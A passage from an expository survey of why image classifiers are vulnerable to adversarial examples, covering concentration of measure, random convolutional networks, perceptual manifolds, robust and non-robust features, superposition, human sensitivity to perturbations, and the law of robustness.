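The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any nearby point whose label differs from the original image's class as an adversarial example. If classes did spread through the cube this way, some of the short moves would also change the correct answer. The theorem also implies little about the L∞ norm. A classifier that compares a single input value with 0.5 satisfies the assumptions, yet a perturbation of up to 8/255 can change its answer for only about 6% of evenly spread inputs.

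### Natural images and human vision

Natural images are not spread evenly through the cube. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the cube looks like television static. The density U can therefore be enormous, and if it is, the guarantee disappears.

Shafahi and colleagues, like Tanay and Griffin before them, tested enlarged MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height of the images this way doubles the L2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier. It also doubles the L2 norm of the image, so extra dimensions alone do not change the relative size of the perturbation. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels, although both have a little over 3,000 values per image. They attribute this to the greater variety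 of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes occupy, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and pictures from ten image generators, each at several resolutions. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around the images, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. For classes of seeds, the geometric mean of the side lengths was 0.45 at 32×32 pixels and 0.05 at 96×96. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for perturbations of realistic size unless the sides are longer than 0.999. The boxes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to make dozens of altered copies of every picture to have enough data,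 but the gap is far too large for this to matter.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. The networks covered four architectures and had either one of three defences or none. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the generated ones. The L2 length of the perturbations still grew, but more slowly than that of the images. If the images had been digits enlarged by copying pixels, the change per value needed to fool the best classifier would have stayed the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks.

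Human vision raises a broader objection to the theorems, which cover any classifier, including a person sorting images into classes. If the assumptions fitted natural images, tiny perturbations should be able to change people's answers too, but the ones that fool networks usually do not. This comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a human visual system and search for the perturbation that would fool it best. Still, the correct class of an image is the one people would give, and that answer survives the perturbations that fool networks. A function that resists them therefore exists, so geometry alone does not force a network to fail. Ford and colleagues mention that people also recognise images in heavy noise better than the networks of 2019 did. This fits their formula, in which fewer errors in noise mean a more distant boundary.

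Concentration of measure explains how almost every input can be close to an error even when the error rate is tiny, if the inputs are spread out as the theorems require. It does not explain why those errors remain after training.

### Networks with random weights

The way networks are built might make nearby errors inevitable, even if the images do not. Some researchers study untrained networks, whose weights are still random. No output of such a network counts as correct or incorrect, so an adversarial example is defined as a nearby input at which the sign of the output changes.

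The first proofs that adversarial examples exist covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives the first proof for convolutional networks, including those of any fixed depth that use the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

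The idea is easiest to follow for units that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), where σ is now the function each unit applies. An input has a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Daniely considers all the inputs produced from x by applying the same rotation to every list. Reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the output, so the output is positive for half of these inputs and negative for the other half (leaving aside exact zeros). Rotations in many dimensions obey an isoperimetric inequality too, so nearly all of these inputs lie close to one whose output has the opposite sign. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so x is typical of these inputs. The proof shows that a nearby sign change exists but gives no way to find it.

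Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied a method and a shorter distance. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output. For an input x with N values, most of them not close to zero, the length of the step is at most a constant times

‖x‖ / √N

For an input with 150,528 values, the perturbation is 1/388 of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture. No general result can guarantee a smaller perturbation, except by a constant factor, because a random linear classifier requires one of this order.

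In the simplified version of the proof, the attacker follows the gradient continuously. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill over that distance lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The network behaves almost linearly over this distance, as Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed.

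Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and smooth units. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to hold for it. Their proof and Daniely's proof for ReLU networks both require the number of input channels to grow at least logarithmically with the number of positions. Daniely's proof for units with σ(−x) = −σ(x) requires only an even number of channels, but it guarantees a short distance only when there are many channels. An ordinary colour image has three channels at any size, so none of these theorems applies directly to photographs.

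The proofs for random weights leave open whether trained networks are also vulnerable. They depend on the network's outputs being small compared with the gradient. Training changes the weights to push the outputs for different classes apart, so a trained network could in principle have larger outputs without a correspondingly larger gradient. Daniely cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that some trained two-layer networks still have adversarial examples, but no comparable proof for deep convolutional networks. The results on random weights suggest that a network starts out vulnerable and that training would have to remove the vulnerability.

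### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

PM(c) = {x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for input x. The set contains far more than photographs, since it includes any pattern of pixels for which this probability is high enough.

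Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by starting from an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then take gradient steps that raise p(c | x), projecting the image back into the permitted range as PGD does, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from many random starting images to get many samples.

They estimate the dimension of the set from the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

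participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours, which are nearly equal in a space of many dimensions. The method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so its results for networks are lower limits.

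| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Manifold of a standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Manifolds of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | not measured |
| Manifold of a standard ResNet-50 (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | not measured |

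CLIP gave a similar result. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images whose embeddings closely matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and measured a participation ratio above 135,000. The ratio was almost the same for a string of random letters, and both sets of images looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because a manifold with so many dimensions fills nearly the whole cube and therefore passes close to every image. They support this with a simple model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds on average 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. But a squared distance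 of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still larger than the scale of real adversarial examples, since a perturbation of 8/255 in every value of such an image has a length of only 1.7.

The main evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from zero to just over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from the random starting image to the manifold grew from close to zero to about 600. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances, with the networks in the same order, and robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

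The samples for a network with a robust accuracy of 43% all looked like noise. For a network with 71%, some samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. None of the developers had trained their networks to lower the dimension.

The correlation is clear, but the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the manifolds could produce it even if high dimension does not make networks easy to fool. The search begins with noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops early and the samples are still almost the random images it started from. Random images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so their participation ratio is close to 3,072 whatever the network has learned. With a robust network, the search has to travel much farther, and the gradients give the samples a common structure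 along the way. The short distance would then explain the high dimension, instead of the other way round. If the search started from photographs and stopped just as early, the dimension measured for a fragile network would probably be close to that of photographs.

Another difficulty is that every non-empty perceptual manifold, by definition, has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, all sufficiently similar images do too. The participation ratio instead describes how the samples spread out, which depends on the search as well as the network. The 0.9 threshold also excludes most photographs from the manifolds of robust networks, which typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed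 95%.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. The figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs rather than the full set of images that a person would confidently call a cat. People still recognise a cat when faint noise changes every pixel, so that full set also extends in every direction. People differ from standard networks in not seeing a cat in static or in a slightly altered picture of a truck.

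Researchers could separate cause from effect by training networks to have manifolds of lower dimension, without using adversarial examples, and then attacking those networks. Salvatore and colleagues propose lowering the dimension to make networks more robust, but they compared only existing networks, 18 in all.

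## Whether the network is mistaken or uses patterns people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that a trained network makes errors on images close to ordinary ones because it has learned something true about its data. They argued that collections of photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not notice, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training only for accuracy does not favor features people recognize, such as ears and tails, over these patterns, so the network uses both.

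### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · φ(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

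It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each input:

average of [ the lowest value of y · φ(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, which means that under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

The earlier example of 3,072 inputs, each offset by 0.02 in the direction of the class and varying randomly by 0.5, contains such a feature. It is the sum of the inputs, with the appropriate signs and scaled as above. Its average y · φ(x) is 0.91, and a perturbation of 8/255 per input lowers this to −0.52. The sum predicts the class, so a classifier that ignored it would do worse on ordinary data.

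### Removing the non-robust features

If features in the data make networks fragile, removing those features should produce more robust networks with the same training method. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained adversarially, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image the label of x. Any feature that the robust network did not use came from the unrelated starting image, so it should not predict the label.

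They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks had L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
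| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Training on the new images gave the network much of the source network's robustness at the smaller budget, and less at the larger one. Almost all of the gain disappears at larger L∞ budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, the network trained on the new images fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 61.6%.

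To find the cause, Crawford and colleagues used the new network to make another set of images in the same way. These resembled their starting images, as images made with an ordinary network do. The new network had apparently reverted to fragile features, even though its training images came from a robust network. The experiment therefore shows that the data affect robustness, but it does not show that filtering a data set can make ordinary training safe.

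### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to perturb each training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to a target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They then relabelled the image as that class, so the resulting images look clearly mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

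In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
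| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lower figures in the last row are the stronger evidence. In that version, the visible content of the training pictures predicts the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would call an ordinary deer a dog. On CIFAR-10, the trained network gave these shifted answers for only 16.2% of the test images and the correct answer for 43.7%, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the trained network gave 65.5% shifted answers and 5.8% correct ones.

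The results with random targets could have another explanation, because a perturbation towards "cat" may also make a picture very slightly more catlike in ways that a person could see if the changes were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten robust features. The classifier labelled 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on random targets, and 6.8%, less than guessing would achieve, after training on next-class targets. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. The leak of robust features is more serious when compared with the 63.3% for CIFAR-10, but it does not affect the next-class version.

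Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than what their experiments test. Goh pointed out in another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that adding a fragile but useless feature to a robust and useful one can produce a combination that meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such combinations cannot explain their results, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part and the network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

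The claim could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns are in the data, networks trained on different samples of the same data will learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a shared pattern will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

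### Adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit errors peculiar to one network. Let f be the network under attack, t the target class and y the correct one. The attack uses ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and minimises

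L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks correct. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack made f output the target label for 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples produced the target label on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on the new images classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, as expected if it had learned from the visible content. The new perturbations had changed the original network's output without adding anything that helps to recognise the target class.

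Nakkiran also built a task in which no fragile pattern predicts the label. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight random noise, and one label in ten is wrong. With pixel values near −1 for black and +1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands any perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through 10,000 training images, before it had begun to fit the wrong labels. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the images, including the mislabelled ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

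In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues deny having claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone are responsible. They argue that fixing a network's faults will not be enough as long as fragile patterns in the data help it classify correctly. This is a fair reading of their original paper, though its title suggested the stronger claim. They also count Nakkiran's result in their favour, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones a new network could learn nothing from.

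### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random weights and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. A score of 0 means that the attack does not change this output, and a score of 1 means that it changes the output as much as switching between two normal images of the classes involved typically would. An attack that scores below 0.1 therefore mostly exploits faults of one network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that score below 0.1.

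| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At very small perturbation budgets, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploit faults of its own. At the usual budget of 8/255, hardly any do, because PGD follows the gradient, which points mainly towards patterns that all the copies have learned.

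The two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, 95% of the PGD examples kept the attacker's label, while 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, cut the share of network-specific examples at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the patterns that the copies share harder to exploit. When an attack followed the copies' gradients, fooling the network still took a perturbation of about 3/255 on average, compared with about 13/255 for an adversarially trained network.

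One weakness of this measure is that the copies share an architecture and a training method, so they may also share mistakes that reflect nothing useful in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the training method matters a great deal. They made robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained networks on them with and without labels. They measured how well a linear classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with normal images.

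Networks trained with labels scored 0.88 on the robust images and 0.65 on the non-robust ones. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, the scores were 0.78 and 0.07. With a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, they were 0.86 and 0.14. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

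Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features. They use "real" in a stricter sense than the next-class experiment, which tested only whether the patterns could predict the labels of new images. The patterns could, and that result still stands. But their conclusion does mean that similar data are not enough for an attack to transfer between networks, which must also have learned to use the data in a similar way.

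### More features than dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025), Gorton and Lewis offered a rival explanation based on how a network stores what it has learned. Here a feature is anything the network represents, such as "furry" or "has wheels", and each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If the layer represents more than 500 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

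Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ for how strongly the feature is present. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

reading = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the total amount that other features add to the network's reading of feature j because they overlap with it. Normal inputs contain few features at once, so interference stays small, and the network can suppress it with a threshold. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading by 0.5, ten times as much as raising feature j itself by 0.05. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because its many parts are unrelated.

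Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units, makes networks easier to attack. They used toy networks trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when their inputs are zero more often. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary toy networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

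Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, which should be harder when many features overlap. Reconstruction errors were smaller for more robust networks. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as normal images, but FGSM examples activated only about 2% more.

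The autoencoder results fit both explanations. If adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, fewer features remain to overlap, and its activations should become easier to reconstruct whether or not the overlap caused the errors. Elimadi (2026) proposes this sequence in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In a toy network with 30 strong inputs and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed all 70 weak inputs and no strong ones at each of the four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training removed no inputs. But the task's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the strong inputs were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and at one sparsity level the perturbation was about seven times as long as a typical weak signal. The network also had no labels to predict, so Elimadi could only approximate the original definition of a non-robust feature.

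*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence that interference can cause errors. Its toy task divides the inputs into groups, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum, so the correct answer is known even after a perturbation. When the network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples whose directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When it had as many dimensions as classes, PGD found none in 1,000 attempts, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

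Results on the same task suggest a different explanation, that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when neighbouring classes tended to be active together and all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement.

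The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 59% of normal images correctly. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. This test covers only the last layer, and superposition may matter more in earlier ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

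Superposition cannot be necessary for adversarial examples, since the linear classifier with 3,072 weak inputs computes only one score and so has nothing to superpose. The example of the black and white squares shows that non-robust features cannot be necessary either. For photographs, experiments do not yet distinguish between the two explanations. Both predict that attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data, and Gorton and Lewis think that perturbations can teach a new network because they contain overlapping pieces of useful features. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition in an image classifier without changing its data, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

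### Do people respond to the same patterns?

Salvatore and colleagues, who measured perceptual manifolds, assume that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. That is true of ordinary viewing, but more sensitive tests have found small effects. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations of up to 32/255 on several image networks at once, then showed people the pictures for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. People choosing between two classes, such as cat and dog, made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down control matters because any visible noise could make a picture harder to recognise.

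Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of one picture, perturbed towards different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture contained no cat. People picked the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more than half the time, even with a budget of only 2/255. A choice between two nearly identical pictures can reveal a preference too faint to change what someone calls the object. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a budget of 3/255 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.1% to 3.7%. People seem weakly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks rely on, which makes it less likely that these patterns are pure accidents of network design.

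### What kind of error it is

An adversarial photograph is in the error region under all of these explanations, because the correct class is the one people would give. The explanations differ on how the learned function came to be wrong there. With the black and white squares, the network fitted f* badly. It had already learned a better rule, but further training on wrong labels spoiled it. Cleaner data or an earlier stop would have prevented the error.

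Superposition would also make the learned function fit f* poorly, because the network has too few dimensions to represent all its features separately. Its compressed representation is nearly right for combinations of features that occur in the data but wrong for those an attacker constructs. Adding dimensions removed the errors in the toy task, but Gorton and Lewis expect that making a large classifier robust would require giving up some of the features that superposition lets it represent.

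If non-robust features are responsible, the network may have fitted its data very well, using a rule that nobody intended. This resembles the artificial task in which two bits always agree and the learner cannot tell which one matters. The problem is harder with photographs, because the non-robust features add information of their own, and more samples from the same source only confirm that they work. The unintended rule can also fail without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to misleading non-robust features.

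The rule people use is not always the better one. In medicine, the correct answer is often a fact about the patient rather than what an observer sees in the scan, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that predictive but fragile patterns are common in such images. A network that detects disease from a pattern no radiologist notices may be right about almost every ordinary scan. An attacker could still add that pattern to a healthy patient's scan, but a network trained to ignore it would lose real evidence of disease in sick patients.

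## What a robust function would need in capacity, data and computation

A network may make errors near ordinary inputs because its architecture cannot compute a robust function, because the training data are not enough to identify one, or because training fails to find one. These causes correspond to approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Theorems about all three differ on how much larger networks, more data or better algorithms could help.

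### Close on average and close everywhere

In 1989, George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it has enough units. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, state the theorem in two forms. The first is for continuous functions, such as a score that varies smoothly from image to image. For any continuous function s on the cube of possible images, and any tolerance η > 0, some network G satisfies

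|G(x) − s(x)| < η for every x in the cube

The theorem's second form covers functions that output a class label. Such a function jumps at the boundary between classes, and a network of continuous units cannot reproduce a jump, so the theorem guarantees a close fit everywhere except on a set of volume at most η. An attacker could search that set for errors, unless it lies in gaps between the classes that no slightly altered image can reach.

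The first form is strong enough to rule out attacks. Suppose each class has an ideal score, and the correct class's score exceeds every other by at least m on every image within the perturbation budget. If each of the network's scores always differs from the ideal one by less than η, the correct class still leads by more than m − 2η. The network therefore classifies every permitted perturbed image correctly if η is at most m/2.

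Training lowers only the average loss on the samples, which does not guarantee a small error at every point. In one dimension, a small average error limits the worst error if the function is not too steep. A spike of height 1 whose sides have a slope of 10 is 0.2 wide at the base. On the interval from 0 to 1, it adds 0.1 to the average error, enough for a developer to notice. In the 3,072-dimensional cube of 32×32 colour images, a spike with the same height and slope fits inside a small cube with sides of 0.2, which takes up one part in 10^2,147 of the volume. Random samples would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who starts nearby can follow the gradient to it.

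Trusov and colleagues blame adversarial examples on the way networks are trained, since by Cybenko's theorem a network with enough units could approximate the robust function that people evidently compute. But the theorem doesn't limit how many units that takes, so a network of practical size may still be too small.

### The distance between classes

Ideal scores with a margin can exist only if the classes are far enough apart. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were no more than 2ε apart, an attacker could turn both into the same image halfway between them, and any label for that image would be wrong for one of the two. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy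 images.

| Data set | 2ε, for the usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances between classes all exceed 2ε. Yang and colleagues construct a robust classifier for any classes separated this way. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. If the CIFAR-10 classes really are 0.212 apart, an image altered by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other. These distances vary continuously with the image, so by Cybenko's theorem a network can approximate them. A network that approximated each distance to within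 0.075 everywhere would resist every attack at the usual budget of 0.031.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on data with separated classes. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that the two conflict, using an artificial task in which random variation makes the classes overlap. *OCCAM* (2024) later found separated classes in Tiny ImageNet too, under several norms.

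The measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two photographs with thousands of values will usually differ by more than 0.2 somewhere, whether or not they show the same kind of object. The classifier also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including those that nobody has photographed. If it had only the training images, it would copy the label of the nearest one, and a new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between samples do not prove that the underlying classes are separated. People's stable answers are better evidence that a robust function exists for photographs.

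### The law of robustness

How large would a network have to be to compute such a function? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, answer this for functions that fit noisy data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the function between any two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′

If f has Lipschitz constant L, its sign gives the class, and f(x) = 1, then no perturbation of x shorter than 1/L can change the predicted class. A smaller L therefore guarantees robustness to larger perturbations.

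The law concerns n samples with d values each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine them. The function has p adjustable parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly with them. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with slope L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. If f fits the samples clearly better than the noise should allow, then with high probability

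L ≥ about √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a slope that stays bounded takes about nd.

The proof begins with a single fixed function of slope L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another, so for at least one of the two labels, its chance of a match is at most about exp(−d/L²). Its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(p) functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the bound.

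The bound cannot be improved much. A function can place a smooth bump of the right height around each training point. The bumps do not overlap because random points in many dimensions are far apart. Storing n points in d dimensions and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million if d counts every value. A wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters, a common choice for this data set, has less than a quarter of that, so the formula gives a slope of at least √(154/36.5), or about 2.1, and the network seems too small. This result depends heavily on what d means. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of the number of pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have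 about 20 dimensions. With that figure, nd would be a million, and the same network would have 36 times as many parameters as necessary.

The estimate for ImageNet is just as uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for this purpose at the time had 100 million to one billion. They assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. But they also cite a measured dimension of about 40, which, multiplied by 14 million images, gives only 560 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative.

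In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) proves a version of the law that includes the omitted constants, which multiply the square root by less than 1/512. For the CIFAR-10 network, this factor lowers the guaranteed slope from 2.1 to at most 0.004, even with the full 3,072 dimensions. The law therefore shows how the required network size grows with the data, but not whether a particular network is large enough.

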